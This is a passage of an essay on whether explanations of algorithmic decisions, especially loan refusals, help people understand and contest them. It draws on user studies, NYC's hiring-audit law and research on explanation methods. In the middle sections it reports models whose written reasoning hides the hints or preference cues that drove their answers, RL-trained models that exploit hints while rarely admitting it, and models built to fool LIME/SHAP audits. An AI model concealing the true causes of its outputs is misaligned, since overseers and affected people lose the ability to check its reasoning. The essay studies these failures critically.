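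On the emails the model got wrong, people who saw the cues were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict. This difference was only just statistically significant, and across all the emails the two groups scored 83% and 81% respectively. A second study used photographs of sparrows, and the two studies had 705 participants in total. Bogani and colleagues conclude that such models help only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and use the controls that let them change a concept and see how the prediction changes.

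The result on errors was probably better because a reader can check a cue against the email. She can see whether the message sets a deadline, but she can't tell from looking at an apartment whether a bathroom is worth $350,000. Similarly, a loan applicant can check "income $40,000, one default" against her own papers, but she has nothing to check the weight of a default against. A bank that wants its disclosure to expose errors should therefore show her the file before the formula.

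Results elsewhere are mixed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested software that helps clinical staff find arousals, which are brief disturbances in a patient's sleep. On a measure that penalises both misses and false detections, staff did 18% better on average with software that showed its workings than with an opaque version. The advantage was about 30% when they used the software to check work already done. But in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), where people forecast demand for bikes, the difference was not significant. The group with the transparent model had an average error of about 109, compared with 116 for the group with the black box.

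Some people fail to understand even a perfectly accurate explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented an AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Highlighting showed which part of each line had decided its class. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, 51 people shown fully correct highlighting predicted the AI's decisions correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

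That average combines 23 people who got at least 80% right with many others who scored close to chance. Only 12 of the 23 could state the rule. The other 11 had learned to predict the AI but couldn't give a reason, so their skill would be of limited use in making a complaint. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Among those with the least accurate highlighting, who scored 53%, more than a third agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

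### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer, which looks like a more readable kind of disclosure. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence a step in that reasoning depends on. They took two models' reasoning on school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write the next step again. If the step changed, it had depended on the deleted sentence. They then asked 80 people to pick the sentence the step depended on from four candidates.

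People chose correctly 29% of the time, when chance would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. A scientific background or experience with AI made no difference. Even where at least half the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

This is a harsh test, because in one question the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which no sensible reader would choose. A person could get that question wrong and still notice a wrong sum. The study is therefore strong evidence that people misread how a model uses its text, but little evidence about whether they can check the content.

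Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) did test that in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. They showed 50 people examples of reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some of the examples. People preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check.

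In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed, and omissions were the hardest errors to spot. A loan officer who thinks a refusal is about right has less reason than the applicant, who starts out disagreeing with it, to look for what the reasoning left out.

### New York's law on hiring software

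Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required any employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs in the city to have a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor (Langley 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). The employer must also publish a summary of the findings and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days beforehand. Fines start at $500. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm, and notes that applicants may also request an alternative method of assessment.

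The published summary compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. Its main figure is the impact ratio, which for a tool that selects candidates is

selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passed 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women would be 0.75. A woman it rejected would learn from the ratio that it passes women less often, but not her own score, what the tool measured, or whether it had misjudged her. A lawyer or regulator could do more with the ratio, since it might reveal a pattern worth investigating. The advance notice is probably more useful to the woman herself, because it tells her about the tool while she can still ask for an alternative.

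Outsiders cannot easily tell how many employers have complied. The law covers a tool only if its output substantially assists or replaces a human decision, so an applicant who finds nothing on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or does not use such a tool.

The best evidence comes from the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was enforcing the law. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had received two complaints in two years, and only 3 of 12 test calls about the law reached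 the right place. The auditors also criticised the department's documentation and its reviews of employers' bias audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city accepted most of the recommendations.

We can infer little from the two complaints about what applicants understood. Perhaps few of them read the notices, or few could see anything to complain about in a table of ratios, or those who called gave up. The gap between one problem and 17 is more informative, because those readers were officials whose job was to check compliance. Whether the department lacked skill, time or interest, giving it the material did not ensure that it noticed what was wrong.

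The city also has trouble getting the information. A later state audit covered the AI tools that New York's own agencies use, and Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on those agencies to declare their tools.

### Experts who read on the public's behalf

Defenders of disclosure can reply that they expected only a critical audience of journalists, auditors and consumer groups to study a model, not every applicant. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms to account without such an audience.

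The apartment experiments provide some good evidence for this reply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their trap by reading the model's weights, from which they could easily see that it would put an absurd value on extra bathrooms. They say a black box would have made this kind of analysis harder. A few specialists who had training and time, and who were looking for a fault, could see exactly where the model would fail from the same numbers that distracted the participants.

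The reply therefore works only if someone in particular has all of these. New York's official reader had a legal duty to look but missed most of the problems. A law that relies on intermediaries should name them, fund their work and have someone else test it occasionally, as the Comptroller did. Expertise also has a limit, as Burrell's classification suggests. A statistician can explain a table of weights to the applicant, but even specialists still understand only small parts of the largest neural networks.

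The choice of audience can also change what experts disclose. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that transparency to the public makes people conceal their actual reasons and invent others for the public. Suppose a credit analyst has a sound statistical reason for using a field but knows that most customers wouldn't understand it. If she has to justify using the field to them, she may publish a simpler reason that isn't the real one. She would have less incentive to do this with a reader who could follow the statistics, but the public would then have to trust that reader's report, with little means of checking it.

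### AI as a translator

Experts are scarce, but an AI system might do much of their reading for them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues this about US federal agencies, whose work courts and Congress struggle to follow. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A recent change to one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble.

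Caputo wants government to be *scrutable*, meaning that the people who oversee or contest its actions can make sense of them, and describes this as roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility. An AI system could explain technical material in plain terms, point out the assumptions behind a conclusion, and let a judge or citizen ask questions about a huge record with little effort. Unlike a printed summary, it could also answer follow-up questions. The loan applicant could ask which parts of the bank's documentation concern people with seasonal incomes, and then ask what an unfamiliar term meant.

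A readable account can help readers who lack time and training, but it does not guarantee a better decision. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted strangers' incomes or reoffending with the help of an AI model. Some also received a language model's written analysis, presented in one of two ways. Neither presentation significantly changed people's accuracy or how often they followed the AI model when it was wrong. Newer language models may write better analyses, but readers would still have to use them well.

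Asking people whether they understood a translated record isn't enough to establish that they did. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries of a model's reasoning as easier to follow than the raw text, but Baer and colleagues' participants show that such ratings can be far from actual understanding. A better test would plant errors, including omissions, in real records and give different readers the original, the translation or no record. The readers would then predict decisions in new cases and look for the errors. The translation would have worked if its readers found more of the errors than the others did without raising more false alarms.

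Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes use language models in place of human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict a system's answer without using the explanation. When that happens, a correct prediction is no evidence that a person would have understood the explanation.

Someone also has to check the translator. Like the bank's summarising agent, it could drop the word "possible" from a possible match with a defaulter, and the applicant is unlikely to notice because she has never seen the original document. Caputo's proposals would help with the AI that agencies use. A dossier would document each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and some updates would require a new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. But the dossier covers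 systems used in an administrative action, and it isn't obvious that this would include a tool that a citizen or a judge uses to read the record.

Some checks would be fairly easy. The translator could link every sentence to its source passage, so that a suspicious reader could compare the two. The bank and the applicant could each use a different translator and argue about the discrepancies in front of the reviewer, although two similar models might drop the same word. Links don't reveal passages that are missing from the translation altogether. To catch those, a competent person has to read at least a sample of the original records in full, so AI translation reduces the number of expert readers the public needs, but the public still needs some.

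## Do explanations report what the system did?

An explanation of a refusal is harder to check than a translation of the bank's records. A competent reader can catch a bad translation by comparing it with the original, but the explanation describes a calculation inside a model, which is harder to inspect. A reader may therefore understand the explanation perfectly and still be unable to tell whether it is true.

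Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that it refused her because her income was too low. The letter is easy to read, and she finds it convincing because she knows she doesn't earn much. But it is faithful only if her income affected her score. If a stranger's default caused the refusal, she now believes something false. A printout of 200 exact Shapley values might be faithful but too long to read and too strange to convince her.

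To find out whether the letter is faithful, someone has to change the file and see what the model does. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions that such tests can check. They were written for the reasoning that language models produce, but they also suit the bank's letter. The stated reasons must affect the output, so raising the income in her file should raise her score. The explanation must also include every critical cause. If her score jumps when the bank deletes the default, a letter that mentions only income leaves out what she most needed to know. Barez and colleagues add that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that this isn't strictly necessary. That seems right, since a faithful account of flawed reasoning has to include the flaws.

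### Many explanations for one refusal

An explanation is harder to check when a refusal has no single true reason. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this is generally the case for complicated models. Such a model computes a score from all the fields together, and how much of the score to credit to each field depends on choices that the model does not determine.

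One such choice is the comparison group. In the invented Shapley example, the applicant's income lowered her score by 6.5 points and her debts lowered it by 4.5, compared with the average applicant. Suppose the bank instead compares her with carpenters who all earn $40,000, as she does. Her income now has a Shapley value of zero, because it doesn't distinguish her from anyone in the group, and her debts account for the whole difference between her score and the group's average. Her file, the model and her score are the same as before, and both sets of Shapley values are correct.

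The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in German Credit, a public dataset with 20 fields about each loan applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model still worked for another that had reached the same decision. On a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could have quite different Shapley values for a patient on whom they agreed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies this last effect by keeping the explanation method fixed and comparing models whose predictions agree.

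Two models can reach the same answer by using different fields, so differences between them need not mean that any explanation is unfaithful. Some explanations are better than others even without a single true reason. The bank can check a counterfactual by running the altered file, although many other counterfactuals may also be true.

### How much the methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy given as a reason to refuse a loan in one explanation and as a reason to approve it in another.

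To measure this, Krishna and colleagues compared the fields that two methods, A and B, ranked as most important:

feature agreement = (number of fields in the top k of both A and B) / k

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a field only if it has the same position in both lists. If one method lists income, debts and missed payments, and the other lists debts, income and age, their feature agreement is two thirds and their rank agreement is zero.

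"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" applied six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the fields in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because it has 20 fields and COMPAS only seven, and it was severe on news text, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. But on photographs, LIME and the version of SHAP ranked the parts of the picture in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90.

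Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Later work partly explains the disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of the methods compute different quantities, so there was no reason to expect them to agree. It recommends that anyone reporting a real disagreement first check that the two methods explain the same output, use the same fields and comparison group, and have run for long enough. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods treat missing fields and interactions between fields, and looks for regions of the data where explanations agree.

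This helps a data scientist, who can look up what each method computes. The applicant reads only that her income "contributed most", and isn't told whom she was compared with. A bank could at least name the comparison group in its letter.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

An engineer debugging the loan model benefits from many explanations, since each might reveal a different fault. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. A refused applicant and her bank are in an adversarial context, and the bank can choose which explanation she sees.

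Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give a fictional example in which Bob refuses Alice a loan. He tells her, truthfully, that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob has said that he prefers explanations that change as few fields as possible, so by his own rule he should have given her the second explanation, which changes only one.

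Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch the provider, using a public dataset. They generated ten counterfactuals for each person with a standard program that searches at random, and the provider avoided any that changed sex, marital status or relationship. When the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the real file, an auditor with all the code could see that it often hadn't. When the provider claimed to choose the one that changed the fewest fields, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, because so many counterfactuals tied for the fewest changes. Of the first 100 cases, 8 showed that the claim was false.

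Random variation also made it harder to tell when a search had avoided sensitive fields. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the search that avoided them changed fewer fields on average than the search that was free to use them. A provider can also look at all the candidate explanations first and then announce whichever selection rule favours the one it prefers. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust standard, reproducible procedures more than attempts to detect manipulation afterwards. Under such a procedure, the bank would commit to a method, a selection rule and the random settings before it refuses anyone.

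More direct deception is also possible. Many of the altered files that LIME and SHAP rely on don't resemble any real applicant's. Researchers have built models that discriminate on real files but not on the artificial ones, so the explanations show no sign of discrimination. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a variant in which the explanation program queries a harmless substitute instead of the real model, so the explanation is faithful to the substitute.

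Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. To check them, she must be able to run files through the model, and with that access she can test the model for discrimination herself. This argument is convincing for a regulator. It is less helpful to the applicant, who wants to know about her own case and can't run files through the model. But the argument depends on the bank choosing the question. If the applicant could name the field to change, as Stewart's proposal for submitting altered files would allow, the bank would lose most of that choice.

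### Written reasoning and the cues behind it

Many language models write out their reasoning, which seems to avoid the problem of competing explanations because it comes from the model itself. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning and found that 21.7% relied on it as an account of the model's internal computation or for a safety claim. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on it for interpretability.

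In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning mentions what changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends their study. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful account should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models came to use the hints more, but mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

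Young ran the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and always hinted at a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to it. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size had little to do with it, but the type of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint told the model | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
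|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The figures above also rest on the judgments of a single language model. When Young used keyword matching followed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Any mention of the professor passed the keyword test, but under the single judge's criterion the reasoning had to rely on the professor's view. Barez and colleagues cite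 a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Even by the more generous method, the reasoning left about one switch in six unexplained.

A user often sees only the final answer, which usually discloses less than the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. In cases where the model followed a hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not the answer 55.4% of the time, and in neither 11.8% of the time. The measure is crude, since words like "pattern" and "source" can appear for other reasons. But GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained hint-related words 93% of the time and its answers never did, a difference that is hard to explain by unrelated uses of those words. If a bank used such a model, a letter based on its final answer could omit a cause stated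 in its reasoning.

Hints in an exam question are also rather artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open models about matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and included evidence of a person's leanings. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as a search of emails. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference. They then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the evidence.

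Among answers that matched the preference, all 15 models stated this decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Each question had two sides, so some answers would have matched by chance, and a match in an answer that doesn't state the decision doesn't prove that the evidence caused it. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the evidence. Their finding is worrying for the bank because its agents get nearly all their information about an applicant from tools and raw documents.

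### Text that is easy to check

One response is to train models to write more clearly. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a language model to write solutions to school maths problems that a weaker model could check. Readers can catch errors in a solution if they can follow every line. But the training rewards solutions that a checker can verify, whether or not they show how the model found the answer.

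Barez and colleagues describe an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computations as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a remembered table of rough sums. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That explanation is easy to check and gives the right total, but it doesn't fully describe what the model did.

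Whether an explanation reports what the model did hardly matters for an arithmetic problem, because a valid method justifies the answer however the model reached it. It does matter for a loan refusal. The model could refuse an applicant because of her postcode, then write a clear and accurate argument about her debts, and a reviewer who checked every sentence would find no mistake.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of written reasoning changes where the model ends up. They stopped the reasoning at many points and had the model finish it 50 times from each. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches its original final answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) the probability once it has added step a. The step's contribution is

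A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, the probability didn't change. The second time, in almost the same words, it rose from about 52% to 94%, because the model had found a sign error. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone, and the models did poorly, as Levy and colleagues' human readers had. A step that adds nothing to the probability may still be logically necessary, if the model would reliably have written something equivalent anyway. So A measures what was still undecided at that point, rather than whether the step was logically necessary.

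Du and colleagues also gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas. At least one reasoning step clearly changed the likely answer in 58% of its responses without a hint, but in only 15% with one. In most of the hinted responses, the answer was apparently settled before the reasoning began, but the model still wrote a page of readable argument.

Checking that an answer is correct doesn't show whether the explanation reports what the model did. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning is and whether its answer is correct.

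### When an incomplete explanation is good enough

Defenders of explanations can reply that these tests are too strict. Scientists often explain with idealised models that leave out most of the detail. An engineer can ignore air resistance when she works out how long a dropped hammer takes to land. Fleisher makes this argument for AI. Barez and colleagues accept it, and don't expect written reasoning to describe every internal calculation as long as it identifies the important causes and how they fit together.

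Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) show in *Would this change your answer?* that a very incomplete explanation can work well. The language model Gemma 3 27B read a short piece of code and misstated the range of numbers it could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. They suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled the model. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. Their explanation leaves out nearly everything about the 27-billion-parameter model, but it correctly predicts the effect of changing the names.

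Predictions of this kind are a good but demanding test of an idealised explanation. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict the effect of such edits. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from reading the conversation alone. They also studied models that write out their reasoning, and found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints.

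But an explanation can be good enough for one decision and misleading for another, just as the hammer calculation would be useless for a feather. In Hinns and colleagues' example, Alice got a raise, reapplied two years later and got the loan, so Bob's explanation worked as recourse even though it left out her gender. It was badly misleading as grounds for a complaint, because her gender was the one fact that would have shown discrimination.

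The reply therefore holds only when the omissions don't matter to the reader's decision. An applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt doesn't need to know about a hundred fields that barely affect her score. But if she is deciding whether to challenge the refusal, she needs to know about anything that could make it wrong or unlawful, however little it affects her score, because even a small effect can push her below the threshold.

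Unlike the engineer who ignores air resistance, the bank may have a good deal to gain from leaving something out. So the applicant or a regulator should decide which omissions the bank has to test by rerunning her file. Changing only her recorded gender would not be enough, because a model can pick up much the same information from other fields. Even if the bank reported every result truthfully, she would know only how the model had treated her file. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this is seldom enough to show that the decision was wrong.

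## Does an explanation give grounds to overturn a decision?

Suppose the bank has removed the stranger's default from the applicant's file. Her score rises from 0.74 to 0.78, but the threshold is 0.80, so the bank still refuses her. It sends her a faithful counterfactual, which she fully understands: she would have got the loan with an income of $42,000 instead of $40,000. (These figures are again invented.) She knows what would have changed the decision, but not whether the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues have worked out what would show that a decision was wrong, and they find that explanations of this kind are not enough.

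### What makes a refusal wrong

They distinguish three decisions about the same person. The *normatively correct* decision is the one the bank would make if it could see the future. Let y be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not, and let a decision of 1 mean that the bank lends. Then the normatively correct decision is

d* = y

The bank can't see y, so it accepts some risk of error and goes by her file. Write p̂ for the model's estimate, so that p can stand for the true probability that someone with her file repays. If x is her true file, the *epistemically correct* decision is

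d(x) = 1 if p(x) > t, and 0 otherwise

The *actual* decision uses what the bank really has, which is the estimate p̂ and a recorded file x̃ that may contain mistakes:

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > t, and 0 otherwise

Of 100 people whose true chance of repaying is 78%, about 78 would repay. If the bank's threshold is 80%, refusing all of them is epistemically correct but normatively wrong about 78 times. "Correct" here means by the bank's own standards, whether or not those standards are morally good.

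An applicant who finds fault with the bank may have established any of four things.

| Level | What she has shown |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would repay |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true file deserves a loan at the bank's threshold |
| Somewhere contestability | The bank decides wrongly about some file close to hers |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some file close to hers |

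Only normative and epistemic contestability concern her own case. Somewhere inaccuracy is worth very little, since almost every model is slightly off somewhere.

### An error next door

An explanation can reveal a mistake only if it clashes with something the reader already believes. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues used the German Credit data to train a decision tree that refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger request to hurt the applicant's chances. The tree was certainly bad. They had let it grow without limit, and it was right 68% of the time, when approving everybody would have been right about 70%. Even so, the clash with that expectation doesn't establish that this applicant deserved the loan.

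The belief here is a continuity rule that two nearly identical applicants should get the same decision. Suppose the rule is correct for the applicant and for the altered file in her counterfactual. The epistemically correct decision is then the same for both, but the model refuses one and approves the other, so it must be wrong about exactly one of them. It may have wrongly refused her, or it may equally well have rightly refused her and wrongly approved the other file. The theorem establishes only that there is an error close to her.

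A made-up example shows that when one applicant is refused and a similar one is approved, the error can be in the approval. Each applicant's file is a single number x between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model estimates that chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. For an applicant at x = 0.20, the model estimates 40% and correctly refuses. For an applicant at x = 0.26, it estimates 52% and wrongly approves. The applicant at 0.20 has found a real inconsistency, but the way to fix it is to refuse the applicant at 0.26.

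The applicant with a score of 0.78 would struggle to get even that far. Any threshold has to separate some people who are almost alike, so a perfectly accurate model would also produce counterfactuals like hers. She would first need a reason to think that $40,000 and $42,000 belong on the same side of the threshold.

A LIME explanation can conflict with a monotonicity rule, such as the belief that more income should never lower a score, even when the decision is correct. In the same invented world, for a person at x = 0.60, the true chance of repaying rises with x but the model's estimate falls, and LIME's slope accurately reflects that fall. The model still correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, although nearly all its estimates in this range are wrong. The theorem for LIME also requires the fitted line to match the model closely, because a slope with the wrong sign might otherwise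 come from a poor fit.

With anchors, the conflict is between two sets of sufficient reasons. Suppose that large savings are enough to deserve a loan, and an anchor shows that the bank refuses nearly everyone who wants a long repayment period. If enough files near the applicant's combine large savings with a long period, the bank must be refusing some people it should accept. But the applicant may not have large savings herself. If she did, her refusal would be wrong, but she could show that from the rule about savings and the refusal letter, without the anchor.

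Court cases also give little sign that explanations help people win challenges. Stewart graded the explanations that challengers in the survey of legal disputes over algorithms had received. Among challengers with some access to evidence, those with a detailed explanation won 34 of 36 finished cases, and those with no explanation won 33 of 35. Four challengers had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four lost. These figures can't rule out that explanations help, because lawyers' choice of cases distorts them and the last group is so small.

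### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that do bear on the applicant's own case.

| What she obtains | Invented result | What it suggests about her refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The decisions of 20 equally good models | 9 approve her and 11 refuse her | It depended on which model the bank happened to pick |
| Her true income | A clerk typed $40,000 for $46,000, and the corrected file scores 0.86 | The bank's own model would approve her |
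| A fact the model has no field for | Her brother has signed a guarantee to cover missed payments | She may be a better risk than her file indicates |

The 20 models come from choices the bank's developers could reasonably have made differently, such as the random seed or the settings for training. If they picked one at random, and her file is accurate, the chance that they picked a model that decides her case wrongly is at least

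θ = min { share of models that approve her, share that refuse her }

The 11 models that refuse her are wrong if the bank ought to lend, and the 9 that approve her are wrong if it ought to refuse. So we can prove that at least 9 of the 20, or 45%, are wrong about her without knowing which decision is right.

The 45% figure is the chance that a model drawn at random from the 20 would approve her, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. Because it counts the smaller group of models, it can never exceed 50%, and so it can never show that a refusal was probably mistaken. It does show that the bank has weak grounds for preferring refusal to approval. That seems enough to meet Huang and Grote's triggering standard and get her a review, but it does not seem enough to reverse the decision by itself, since 11 of the 20 models still refuse her.

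She should ask for the 20 scores as well as the count. If they all lie between 0.78 and 0.82, the models' estimates for her are close, and the threshold happens to fall among them. If they range from 0.55 to 0.95, the bank knows very little about people like her and has a much better reason to look for more information. A small sample also tends to understate the disagreement. If all the possible models split exactly evenly, the minority in a random sample of 20 would average about 41%.

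In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose the same number and call it the *conflict ratio*. They note that the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons", and suggest that makers give deployers a tool that computes the ratio for anyone. A maker might reply that accuracy figures for groups are enough. Even under the proposal, the applicant would have to get the ratio from the bank that deploys the system.

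Their experiments also show how easily a bank could miss disagreement between models. In artificial data where half the cases had random, 50/50 outcomes, they trained 10,000 decision trees with varied settings on the same 8,000 records, and the trees disagreed far less than they should have. Just 200 trees, each trained on a random resample of 800 records, came much closer to the correct level of disagreement. But resampling can't add borrowers whom the bank never accepted, so twenty models may agree about a carpenter only because they all lack the same records.

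### Are the rival models really on a par?

The argument from disagreement fails if the rival models are worse than the bank's. Frohnapfel and colleagues counted a tree as comparable if its accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the best accuracy, about 78%. A bank could fairly object that a model with 68% accuracy is not comparable to its own. Freiesleben and colleagues use a stricter test and count only models that the bank's own selection process could have produced.

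A deeper objection is that when two models disagree widely, at least one of them can be improved. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves this and shows how to do it. Suppose model A gives a large group of applicants an average repayment chance of 85%, while model B gives the same group 70%. If 72% of such borrowers repaid, A's average was 13 points too high. The bank lowers A's estimates for the group by that amount, which makes A more accurate, then looks for another group on which the models differ. It repeats this until the models nearly agree about nearly everyone.

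If many applicants get conflicting predictions, the bank should not just call its models equally good, because it could use the disagreement to build a better one. However, the corrections can make the model less interpretable by taking it outside the family it started in, so a readable points table might not stay readable. The models' predictions may also come to agree while still being wrong.

Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, show that two models can give almost everyone nearly the same probability and still recommend different actions for a substantial part of the population. If a lender requires an estimated repayment probability of at least 0.80, for example, an applicant rated 0.79 by one model and 0.81 by the other gets the loan under only one of them. The paper's algorithm therefore adjusts the models to account for decisions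 as well as probabilities. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead accepts some loss of accuracy to reduce disagreement.

Roth and colleagues accept that the models will still differ about a few people, and they imagine one called Kasey. Because there are few people like him, an institution can feasibly send his case to a panel of experts or use whichever estimate favours him.

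Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested the more generous of these ideas on records from Catalan prisons. They built 78 scoring models of similar quality and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a given person 91% of the time, but about 30% of people got conflicting predictions across the 78 models. Most of those people had scores close to the threshold.

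They then gave each person the lowest risk score that any model assigned, which they describe as a built-in appeal. Compared with the single models they started from, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They defend the rule for punishment, where doubt should favour the prisoner. A bank has less reason to adopt it. Each extra model can only add approvals, so a bank that lent whenever any model rated the applicant an acceptable risk would take on more risk than it had chosen to bear.

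### Wrong data

The mistyped income gives the applicant a much stronger case. If the model decides correctly about any file it receives (d̂ = d), and her true file x gets a different decision from the recorded file x̃, then the refusal was epistemically incorrect. The bank could avoid this conclusion only by denying that its model is reliable, and then it would have no good reason for the original refusal.

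The argument depends on the model being reliable, which the argument from rival models gives reason to doubt. She can address this tension by asking the bank to run the corrected file through all 20 models. If 19 of them now approve her, it hardly matters which model the bank prefers.

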